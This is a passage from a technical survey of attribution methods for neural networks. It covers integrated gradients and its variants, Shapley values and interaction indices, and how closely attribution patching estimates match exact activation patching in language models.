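The exact method is not always necessary. The line crossed about 2,600 to 14,000 linear pieces in these networks, but 137 to 269 near-end samples were enough on average to stay within 5% of the exact shares. The trapezoidal rule needed 92 to 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, and for some images the trapezoidal rule did worse. Its advantage in the table depends on slopes that change smoothly, and the slopes in a ReLU network jump. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found cases where 5 samples gave an accurate result but 4 or 6 did not. A single comparison with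 the exact shares can therefore mislead too, and they recommend running the exact method on a test set to choose the number of samples.

Jumps are a particular concern for language models, whose activations often sit on plateaus. If most of the output change happens within 2% of the line, 20 evenly spaced samples may all miss it. Each start point also needs its own samples, so using several multiplies the number of gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used 128 start points, with 512 samples for each of 123 and 2,048 for each of the other five. The final calculation alone took 73,216 gradient evaluations.

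### Slopes from flat stretches

More samples do not help if the exact integral is itself hard to interpret. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) divided the line at the point where the output had completed 90% of its change. In the image classifier Inception-v3, this happened on average 28% of the way from a uniform start image to the photograph. By completeness, the long flat stretch after that point contributed only 10% of the total. But its shares were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first stretch, measured by the square root of the summed squares. Large positive and negative shares cancelled in the total but remained visible in the map. The complete map resembled the map from the flat stretch more than the one from the steep stretch.

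Miglani and colleagues suggest keeping only the steep stretch of the path, so that the shares add up to 90% of the output change. They compared how much the output changed when they hid the highest-ranked pixels with how much it changed when they hid the lowest-ranked ones. The difference was larger for this method than for the full method. Its maps also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the image.

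Walker and colleagues go further with integrated decision gradients, which multiply the slopes at each point by φ′(t), the rate at which the output changes there. Slopes where the output is flat along the path then contribute nothing. They state that this keeps completeness under the same conditions as integrated gradients, but the shares from their formula add up to ∫φ′(t)² dt. For the worked function, that is 55.8 instead of 7, with 37.2 for a and 18.6 for b. Doubling the model's output would also quadruple every share. The shares can rank features, but they must be rescaled to add up to the output change, and even then they do not satisfy linearity.

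A more serious objection to removing flat stretches is that the output can be flat because two large effects balance, not only because the gradients there are noise. For a² − b², whose output stays at 0 along the line from (1, 1) to (2, 2), integrated decision gradients assign 0 to both features instead of 3 and −3. The image results suggest that much of what Miglani and colleagues removed was noise, but we can't tell noise from balanced effects using only the output along the line. We can tell them apart by changing the features one at a time.

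Walker and colleagues' way of choosing sample points avoids this objection because it need not change what the integral measures. They first run the model at evenly spaced points, without computing slopes, and then place most of the gradient evaluations where the output changed. In one example, 31 of 50 samples fell in the first fifth of the line. For their own weighted integral, 50 samples placed this way matched 600 evenly spaced ones. They found little improvement for ordinary integrated gradients, which makes sense because the slopes on the flat stretches also count toward that integral and need accurate sampling.

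Another weighting comes from averaging integrated gradients over every start point on the line, which is the same as weighting the slopes at point t by t. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves this and shows that the shares then fall short of the output change by the average output along the line minus the output at the original start point. For the worked function the average output is 3.75, so the shares add up to 7 − (3.75 − 1) = 4.25. This weighting favours slopes near the end point, which is wrong for an image classifier whose output levels off early.

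### Other paths

Intermediate points on a straight line may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A photograph at half brightness still looks like a photograph, but a point halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" doesn't correspond to any word. The slopes at such points accurately describe the model there, but they may have little to do with how it behaves on real text. Slopes can also be undefined where the function has a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(a, b), where the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink for its whole length.

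Many researchers have therefore replaced the straight line with other paths. Blur integrated gradients starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients chooses each step according to the slopes at the current point. It remains complete, but Sarpong and Commey note that it no longer guarantees equal shares for interchangeable features. *FRInGe* (2026) lists paths that follow the steepest ascent towards another class, and others that start from an image constructed to contrast with the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a group of methods that move through the internal space of an image-generating model, so that every intermediate point resembles real data. This addresses the problem directly, but makes the shares depend on the generating model as well as the model under study.

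Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, use the model's slopes to choose the whole path. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and its output was nearly constant except at the boundary between them. Points deep inside the same crescent had almost the same output, but integrated gradients gave some of them very different shares because the straight lines from the baseline to those points ran mostly through the steep region. Salek and Enguehard define the length of a path as the total amount the output rises and falls along it, and integrate along the shortest path.

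They justify this with a new axiom, under which the sizes of the shares, ignoring their signs, must add up to the size of the output change. According to their theorem, a path method satisfies the axiom exactly when its path is a shortest one. The function a² − b² is a counterexample. From (1, 1) to (2, 2), every path gives shares of 3 and −3, because the function is additive. The straight line has length 0, the shortest possible, because the output does not change along it. But the sizes of the shares add up to 6 instead of 0, so the axiom rules out the only sensible answer. This measure of length also does not determine a path for a²b, because the a-first path, the b-first path and the straight line all have length 7.

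The tested versions use a different measure that also penalises steep slopes in directions the path does not take. These paths cross steep regions quickly, and in tests on photographs they identified influential pixels better than straight lines did. These results support the procedure, but the theorem does not explain them.

Curved paths can also give a share to features with equal start and end values. Salek and Enguehard show a picture of black jets for which integrated gradients, starting from a black image, gives the jets almost no share. The jets can get a share on a path where their pixels brighten and then darken again. This may help to explain why a network recognises a jet, but it is a drawback when dividing the change between two real inputs, because a feature that did not change could receive a share of the output change.

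### Computing only the softmax exactly

A narrower correction uses no intermediate points. If one known step in the network causes most of the error, it computes that step exactly and uses slopes for the rest. Kramár and colleagues do this in AtP*, an improved form of attribution patching, for the queries and keys of attention heads, whose effects pass directly into a softmax.

For a query, the calculation goes as follows:

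1. Run the model on both prompts. Store the queries from the other prompt, and the keys and attention weights from the prompt under study.
2. Run one backward pass to get the slope of the output in every attention weight.
3. Combine the query from the other prompt with the stored keys, and apply the softmax to get the new attention weights.
4. Subtract the old weights from the new ones, multiply each difference by the slope in that weight, and add up the products.

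In the earlier example, a position had an attention weight of 0.01 and patching raised its score by 5. Suppose the output is 10 times this weight. Ordinary attribution patching multiplies the slopes all the way through and estimates a rise of 0.5. Computing the softmax exactly gives a new weight of 0.60, so the repaired estimate is a rise of 5.9. This matches the true effect because everything after the softmax is linear in this example. In a real model, the later layers would still add an error.

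A query affects the scores of all the positions it attends to, and the repair handles these changes together. A key affects only the score of its own position, but for every query that can attend to it. Recomputing each softmax from scratch would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Changing one score scales all the other weights by the same factor, so Kramár and colleagues describe a faster version that takes work proportional to the square of the length. For all queries and keys together, the repair takes less compute than two forward passes.

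The correction still covers only one activation at a time, so it misses the large effect of jointly lowering the scores of two positions that hold the same name.

AtP* also addresses the cancellation between direct and indirect effects. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the slopes that run through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the earlier example with a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect wrongly estimated at −9.9, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect raises the estimate from 0.1 to 10, so the component stands out in the average. Because the average ignores signs, it helps find important components but does not give shares of the output change.

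For neurons, Kramár and colleagues remove part of the error by computing the first-order estimate from the neuron's output instead of its input. The exact effect of patching is the same for either, as long as both values come from the same run, but the estimate from the output doesn't treat the neuron's own activation function as linear.

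## Dividing the effects that features have only together

Integrated gradients uses one rule to divide joint effects between features, and other methods use different rules. When the inputs of the worked function f(a, b) = a²b change from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the output change of 7 consists of 3 from a alone, 1 from b alone and a joint effect of 3. Every complete decomposition has to assign that joint effect somewhere.

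If the inputs change one after the other, whichever changes last gets the whole joint effect. The shares of a and b are 3 and 4 if a changes first, and 6 and 1 if b changes first. The order is arbitrary if the inputs changed together, but if they changed at different times, their actual order is a good reason for choosing one of these answers.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Applied to features, it averages each feature's effect over all possible orders in which the features can be changed. In the worked example, a gets (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 and b gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

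For n features, let f(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their end values and all others have their start values. Then

share of feature i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S change before i.

The formula splits every joint effect evenly among the features that take part in it. An effect that needs k features appears when the last of them changes, and each of the k is last equally often.

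The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that satisfies four axioms. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) lists them as linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. Efficiency is another name for completeness, and dummy means that a feature that never affects the output gets zero. In the proof, the output is a sum of single and joint effects, so linearity lets us divide each effect separately. Features outside an effect get none of it (dummy), features inside it get equal parts because they are interchangeable (symmetry), and these parts must add up to the whole effect (efficiency).

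Integrated gradients also satisfies axioms with these names, but its symmetry axiom is weaker. Suppose u and v both go from 0 to 1 in the function u²v. The output is 1 if both change and 0 otherwise, so u and v are interchangeable for the Shapley value, which depends only on these outputs. Integrated gradients also depends on intermediate values, where u and v are not interchangeable, so it can give them different shares.

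### Where integrated gradients differs

This explains why integrated gradients gives 14/3 and 7/3 for the worked function, while the Shapley value gives 4.5 and 2.5. If u and v are the changes in a and b, the two methods differ only in how they divide the term u²v, which equals 1 at the end point. The Shapley value splits it evenly, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so a receives two thirds of it, which is 1/6 more than its Shapley share.

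For a²b, the Shapley value uses only the outputs at the four combinations of start and end values, which are 1, 4, 2 and 8. The function 1 + 3u + v + 3uv has the same four outputs, so its Shapley values are also 4.5 and 2.5. Integrated gradients also depends on the slopes between the start and end points, so it gives 4.5 and 2.5 for this function but not for a²b.

The Shapley value seems the better choice when intermediate values have no meaning, as with a word that is either present or absent. Its shares also don't depend on the choice of units, because measuring loudness in decibels instead of sound pressure, for example, leaves the four outputs unchanged. Integrated gradients is more suitable when the inputs actually moved gradually along a roughly straight line.

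### The cost and how sampling reduces it

The exact formula needs the output for every set of features, which takes 2ⁿ model runs. That is about a million runs for 20 features and a billion for 30. Sampling avoids most of them:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Begin at the start point and switch the features to their end values in that order, running the model after each switch.
3. Give each feature the output change that its own switch caused.
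4. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

With 100 features and 50 orders, this takes about 5,000 runs. The shares from any one order add up to the full output change, so completeness is not evidence that the sample was large enough. In the worked function, a gets 3 or 6 with equal probability, and after 100 random orders the typical error is still 0.15. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation, and gives exact Shapley values whenever no joint effect involves more than two features.

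Other estimators fit a regression to the model's outputs on randomly chosen sets of features, or reuse every run for all the features. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the model on the sampled sets. They compute the trees' Shapley values exactly and quickly, then use the same runs to estimate a correction for the difference between the trees and the model.

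### Inputs that mix old and new values

Every method that switches features separately runs the model on mixtures of the start and end points, and some mixtures are impossible. In the earlier example of an online service, 50 of 70 requests succeeded in one minute and 100 of 150 in the next. Switching only the number of successes gives 100 successes out of 70 requests, a success rate of 143%. The Shapley value, which is calculated partly from this rate, attributes a rise of 52 percentage points to the extra successes and a fall of 57 to the extra requests. These shares add up to the true fall of 4.8 points, but one of the two mixtures used to calculate them is impossible.

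A trained model returns an output for an unrealistic mixture, but its training gives no reason to trust that output. Suppose two features x and y are equal in all the data. The models x and x + 10x(x − y) then give the same output in every real case. When both features go from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are 1 and 0 for the first model and 6 and −5 for the second. Integrated gradients also gives 6 and −5 for the second model. Its path passes only through points where x equals y, but the slopes there still depend on the model's outputs where x and y differ.

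For text, the mixtures are usually sentences in which a placeholder replaces some of the words. One can instead fill in the missing features from similar real cases, but Janzing and colleagues showed that this can give a share to a feature the model ignores. Treating x and y as one group removes the impossible mixtures and gives the group a share of 1. This leaves the 1 undivided between x and y, which may be right if they never vary separately in the data.

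### Fourteen methods as weighted sums

Deng and colleagues show that many attribution methods differ only in how they hand out the same set of effects. They expand the model in a Taylor series around the start point and sort the terms by the features they contain. Let ψ(i) be the sum of all terms that contain only feature i, and J(S) the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in a set S of two or more. Then

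f(x) − f(x′) = Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

Computing J(S) does not require derivatives. For two features, J(S) is the output with both switched, minus the outputs with each switched alone, plus the output with neither switched. For the worked function, this gives 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3.

Deng and colleagues then write each of fourteen methods in the form

share of feature i = Σ wᵢ,ⱼ ψ(j) + Σ wᵢ,S J(S)

where the weights w determine how much of each effect goes to feature i. The table shows how some of these methods divide the worked function, along with the two ways of switching one feature at a time.

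| Method | Joint effect given to a | Joint effect given to b | Share of a | Share of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, slopes at the start | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Switching a, then b | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Switching b, then a | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Resetting each feature alone from the end point | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.67 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 7 |

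They propose three principles for fair weights:

- **Low approximation error:** the effects that the method uses should account for almost all of the output change.
- **No unrelated allocation:** an effect should go only to the features that take part in it.
- **Complete allocation:** the parts of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

Gradient × input, Grad-CAM and LRP-ε fail on approximation error because they use only first-order terms. Grad-CAM applies slopes to the activations of an image network. LRP-ε is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer.

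Occlusion-1 resets one feature at a time and does not satisfy complete allocation. Each reset removes every joint effect that involves the feature, so the method counts an effect of three features three times. Prediction Difference averages the same calculation over several start values and has the same fault. Occlusion-patch hides a whole patch of an image and gives the full change to every pixel in it, so it also counts effects repeatedly, and it credits pixels with effects that belong only to their neighbours.

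LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, two other methods that work backwards through the layers, treat positive and negative contributions separately. They fail on unrelated allocation because they give features with positive contributions part of the joint effects among features with negative contributions.

The other six methods satisfy all three principles. They are the Shapley value, integrated gradients, Expected Gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many start points), Deep SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT. The principles don't determine whether a should get 4.5 or 14/3, and Deng and colleagues say that satisfying them does not make a method ideal.

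The result is also narrower than its summary. For most of the methods that work backwards through a network, the proofs cover only a single layer. Deep SHAP splits joint effects evenly at each layer, but its final result is not necessarily the Shapley value of the whole network. Gradient × input is a first-order term only if the expansion is around the point where the method computes its slopes. If the expansion is around the start point, slopes computed at the end point count each term as many times as the sum of its exponents, which is why they give 8 and 4 for the worked function.

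A Taylor series may also fail to converge for a large change. The series for the sigmoid around a logit of 0 converges only up to a logit of about 3.14, so it can't describe the earlier rise from 0 to 4. Deng and colleagues checked seven of their formulas on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using only first- and second-order terms. The results were within 3% of the actual shares, but the start points were the same images with random noise added, so the test gives little evidence about large changes. The formula for the Shapley value is safer, because J(S) can be computed from model outputs instead of the series.

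### Reporting joint effects separately

One can also leave the joint effect undivided instead of choosing a rule. For the worked function, this means reporting 3 for a, 1 for b and 3 for the pair. These numbers and the starting output of 1 reproduce all four outputs exactly, which no division into two shares can do.

The list of joint effects grows quickly. One hundred features have 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four. Stopping at pairs shortens the list, but the joint effects of larger groups must then be divided among the remaining terms, which brings back the original problem.

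Interaction indices are rules for dividing the effects that features have only together. If the output is the product abc and all three features go from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. It doesn't rise unless all three change. The pair (a, b) has no joint effect while c is 0 and a joint effect of 1 once c is 1. The Banzhaf interaction index averages the two cases and gives each pair 1/2. The Shapley–Taylor index divides the triple effect evenly among the three pairs, so each gets 1/3. Faith-Shap, which uses the values that best fit the outputs for all sets of changed features under a particular weighting, gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. The Shapley–Taylor values add up to 1, the total change in output, and so do the Faith-Shap values, but the Banzhaf values for the pairs alone add up to 1.5.

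Integrated Hessians extends integrated gradients to pairs of features by applying it twice, first to the model and then to each feature's share. The results add up to the total change, but they do not isolate the joint effect. For the product ab, with both features going from 0 to 1, the whole change is joint, yet the method gives only half of it to the pair and a quarter to each feature alone. For the worked function, it gives 3.94 to a, 1.61 to b and 1.44 to the pair, although the joint effect is 3. The method also relies on second derivatives, which are zero inside the linear regions of a ReLU network.

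Joint effects of more features are also harder to estimate from samples. Thies and colleagues prove that for one common estimator of the joint effects of k features, the bound on the variance grows with the total number of features to the power k − 1. Their correction to the tree model therefore helps with single features but can make results worse for triples.

### How large and how sparse joint effects are

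An account that includes joint effects could still be short if only a few of them matter. Experiments on language models partly support this. Most of these experiments hide random sets of words, record the output, and measure how well a short list of effects predicts it, using R², the fraction of the variation in the output that the prediction explains.

A prediction without joint effects can have a high R² even when joint effects are large. For the four outputs of the worked function, the best such prediction has an R² of 0.92, although the joint effect makes up 43% of the output change. The prediction uses 4.5 for a and 2.5 for b, and each of these values includes half of the joint effect.

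In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found large joint effects in texts with up to about 2,000 words. Their example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where "never" and "fails" are positive only together. Testing all combinations of words would be impossible, so they used an error-correcting code, which can recover messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to hide. They then used the pattern of outputs to identify which groups of words have large effects. This still takes tens of thousands of model runs per text.

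The table gives some of their results for film reviews, for DROP (questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic) and for HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles). The number of effects includes those of single features.

| Task and length | Effects found | R² with joint effects | Best R² with one number per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
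| Reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Joint effects matter most for short HotpotQA inputs, as expected when the answer depends on combining sentences. Finding few effects in long texts is weaker evidence of sparsity than it looks, because the method searches for a short list. On DROP, that list leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and many small effects could account for the rest. In the shortest reviews, where the fit is nearly perfect, the list contains 37% of all possible effects.

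*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to SPEX, found that when three words had a large effect together, the pairs among them usually did too, and that larger groups of features followed the same pattern. Decision trees learn such patterns easily, so Butler and colleagues trained trees on the model's outputs for masked inputs and read the effects from the trees. This took about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally good predictions, and about 200 effects were enough in the two tasks they checked.

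Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, analyzed only ten words or phrases per prompt so that they could measure every combination. They allowed two kinds of effects, one that requires all the words in a group and one that requires at least one of them. On average, between 10 and 79 of the 2,048 possible effects were noticeable, depending on the model. That range covers image and 3D shape models as well as language models. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs with an R² of 0.997. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) report similar sparsity in language models from several families.

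This is the best evidence for sparsity, but it covers only ten chosen words, and allowing two kinds of effects makes it easier to find a short list of effects that fits. Ten words have 1,024 masked versions, each with one output to match, but there are 2,048 possible effects, so many different lists fit equally well.

Joint effects among internal activations can be much smaller. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions that often have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active directions and predicted the output by adding up the directions' individual effects. In Mistral-7B, on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, this left a median of 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% when they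 divided the same part of the activation into 16 random directions. The size of joint effects therefore depends on the choice of features. It also depends on the size of the change, because removing only half of each direction's contribution reduced the unexplained part in eight of nine settings.

The result was very different for steering, which adds directions to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on exam questions. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including the interactions between all pairs reduced this to 39%, so interactions among larger groups or errors in the fit must account for the rest.

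The two kinds of experiment also seem to give opposite results on how joint effects change with depth. Ma and colleagues usually found smaller joint effects in later layers, while Butler and colleagues found that attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B interacted more in later layers. But Butler and colleagues switched off whole heads and measured accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Measuring accuracy can therefore create joint effects even if the heads' contributions to the logits add up.

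### One number per feature or a longer account

Some uses require one number per feature. If two departments must share a cost, for example, somebody has to divide the joint part, and the Shapley value's even split is easy to explain and defend. The size of the joint effect should still appear next to the shares. A reader who sees only 4.5 and 2.5 would expect undoing the change in a to lower the output by 4.5, but it lowers the output by 6.

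Keeping joint effects separate is more useful for finding out why a model fails. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the word "trolley", which is hard to act on. One harmful joint effect involved both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, an explanation one can test by rewording the question.

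However, a list of 200 effects is hard to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that joint effects are harder to interpret than single scores. A practical compromise is to report the effect of each feature alone, the few largest joint effects, and the sum of the remaining joint effects as a single number. If that sum is large, the short list is inadequate, and dividing the sum among the features would hide this.

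## How accurate the methods are inside language models

Researchers can test attribution patching by comparing its estimates with the exact effects that activation patching measures, but error rates from different studies are hard to compare. When Gemma-2-9B completes statements of fact, the first-order error is 1.8% in one study and 61% in another. The 1.8% is the total error across thousands of neurons divided by their total effect. The 61% covers only the five attention heads with the largest effects and uses a different denominator.

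### Poor estimates that found good circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used first-order estimates to find circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The method estimates the effect of every connection between two components and keeps the connections with the largest absolute estimates. The paper compared it with ACDC, which works through the network and uses activation patching to find and remove connections that hardly affect the output. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. Surprisingly, the first-order method matched these circuits better than ACDC on two of the tasks, and it took far less computation.

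Yet in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and Syed and colleagues infer that the estimates were about twice too large. But noisy estimates alone would give a slope of about a half. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and the correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimates and the exact effects had almost the same spread. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few connections with very large estimates. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation at one of these connections from its old value to its new one, the output curve bent away from the straight line given by the starting slope.

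A method can match a known circuit without estimating effects accurately, because it only has to score the circuit's connections higher than the rest. In the task with the John and Mary sentences, only six connections outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25. The hand-made circuits used for comparison may also contain mistakes. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the connections that the first-order method had kept improved the match further, and Syed and colleagues recommend using the first-order method before ACDC.

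They also had to avoid the output measure that the developers of ACDC recommend, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from those of the intact run. This divergence is zero in the intact run and cannot be lower, so every slope there is zero. First-order estimates are therefore all zero, even when the actual change is not.

### Error rates across models and tasks

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact effects in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters on three tasks. The name task uses sentences like the one about John and Mary, with the names swapped in the second version. The year task uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. In the fact task, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement. For years and facts, the second version of the prompt has a random token in one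 position. They measured the output as the log probability of the correct next token.

Their main measure of accuracy is the top-5 relative error, which is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. If the exact effects range from −0.2 to 0.8, an error of 20% means the estimates for those five components are off by 0.2 on average.

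The table gives this error as a percentage for attention heads. The GIM method changes the backward pass through the softmax, because the softmax can hide the importance of positions that contain the same information.

| Model | Task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten samples | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
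| GPT-2 | names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Pythia-410M | names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-2 | years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

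On the name task, five second-order steps remove more than 80% of the error in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, where swapping the names changes the activations a lot, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Three or more steps avoid this, but five steps reduce the error only from 22.3% to 18.0%.

On the fact task, no correction helps much, and curvature is unlikely to explain the remaining error. When integrated gradients is applied to one head at a time, its result converges to that head's exact effect as the number of samples grows, so Zhang and Wang treat it as the limit of attainable accuracy. Yet for Pythia-410M on the name task, its error rose from 17.3% with 10 samples to 18.5% with 35. Samples can miss a narrow jump in the output, but if that were the cause, it would be a coincidence that five second-order steps and ten gradient samples, which use different points,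 left errors of 40.7% and 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B on facts. It seems more likely that the exact experiment changed something different from what the slopes measure. If so, the errors of 50% and more on the fact task overstate the harm done by the linear approximation.

### Which components have the largest errors

Zhang and Wang also report the median relative error over all tested components and prompts. These percentages are not comparable with the errors for the top five components, because the typical component has a much smaller effect.

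| Component | Model | First-order | Second-order, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Neurons, patched at their output | Pythia-410M | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Neurons, patched at their input | Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Output of a whole layer of neurons | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 15.7 |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4 | 13.6 |

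Replacing the whole residual stream at one position changes far more of the network's state than replacing the output of one head, and the error is about ten times as large. The error also depends on the type of replacement. For heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% when the new values came from a prompt that differed by a random token, 16.1% when they came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when they were set to zero.

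When neurons are patched at their input, most of the error comes from the neuron's own activation function, and taking the slope at the output removes it. The exact effect is the same in both rows for neurons, so the activation function must account for the gap between 35.2% and 4.3%. The gap is nearly as wide in Pythia-2.8B, at 35.4% and 6.2%. Zhang and Wang's conclusion that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component therefore doesn't hold for these neurons. It holds for attention heads, because their outputs enter the rest of the network through a linear step and any curvature must lie further on.

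How GIM compares with other methods also depends on the error measure. It lowered the median error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for one second-order step. But its top-5 error was worse than plain attribution patching's in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM is meant for finding circuits, where many activations change together, so poor estimates of a single head's effect are not necessarily a defect.

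### Detecting the bad estimates

The reliability score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang tested how well it identifies estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. They report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50%. Flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that a user would flag 40% of the components to find most of the roughly 16% with large errors.

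Zhang and Wang then sorted the components into four equal groups, once by the size of the activation change and once by the size of the true effect. In every group except the lowest, the AUC was above 0.97 for all the models they tested. One likely reason these results differ from the overall AUC is that the lowest group contains changes and effects close to zero, where noise can dominate both the score and the relative error. Another is that each group's AUC compares only components of similar size, while the overall AUC also compares tiny effects with large ones.

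The higher figure is useful to anyone who first excludes the components with the smallest changes, which can be done without patching. Sorting by true effect is not an option in practice because it requires the exact measurements that the score is meant to avoid.

Correcting only the flagged components saves computation but can give up much of the benefit. On the name task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement in top-5 error with 28% of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, the correction reached 7% of the components in Pythia-410M and lowered the median error by 10%, compared with 72% when every head was corrected. In Gemma-2-2B, the same threshold reached 19% of the components and lowered the median error by 30%, compared with 90% for every head.

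### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

An exact measurement replaces one estimate, but it also reveals how wrong that estimate was. If errors resemble one another, a few measurements can therefore improve estimates for components that nobody has patched. Zhang and colleagues build a method called Guided-AP on this idea. For a single prompt, with 256 exact measurements for each layer of neurons, it works as follows:

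1. Compute the first-order estimates for all neurons in the layer.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, spread evenly over large and small estimates.
3. Of the other neurons, patch the 192 with the largest estimates exactly.
4. Add the median error of the first 64 to the estimate of every neuron not yet patched.

Suppose the exact effects of five unpatched neurons differ from their estimates by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. Adding 0.3 to every estimate lowers the total absolute error from 1.3 to 0.6, because most of the errors have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

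The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B on names, facts and subject-verb agreement. The error here is the sum of absolute errors in a layer as a percentage of the sum of absolute effects. The times are for the name task.

| Method | Names | Facts | Verbs | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.40 | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
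| Second-order, five steps | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight samples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

The second-order method and integrated gradients corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. Exact patching of those neurons left almost the same error, so most of the remaining error must come from the other 14,000 neurons. Guided-AP is more accurate because it also adjusts the estimates for those neurons.

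The running times also weaken the case for using curvature to correct the estimates. Five second-order steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. On another model, Qwen3-8B, a single Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

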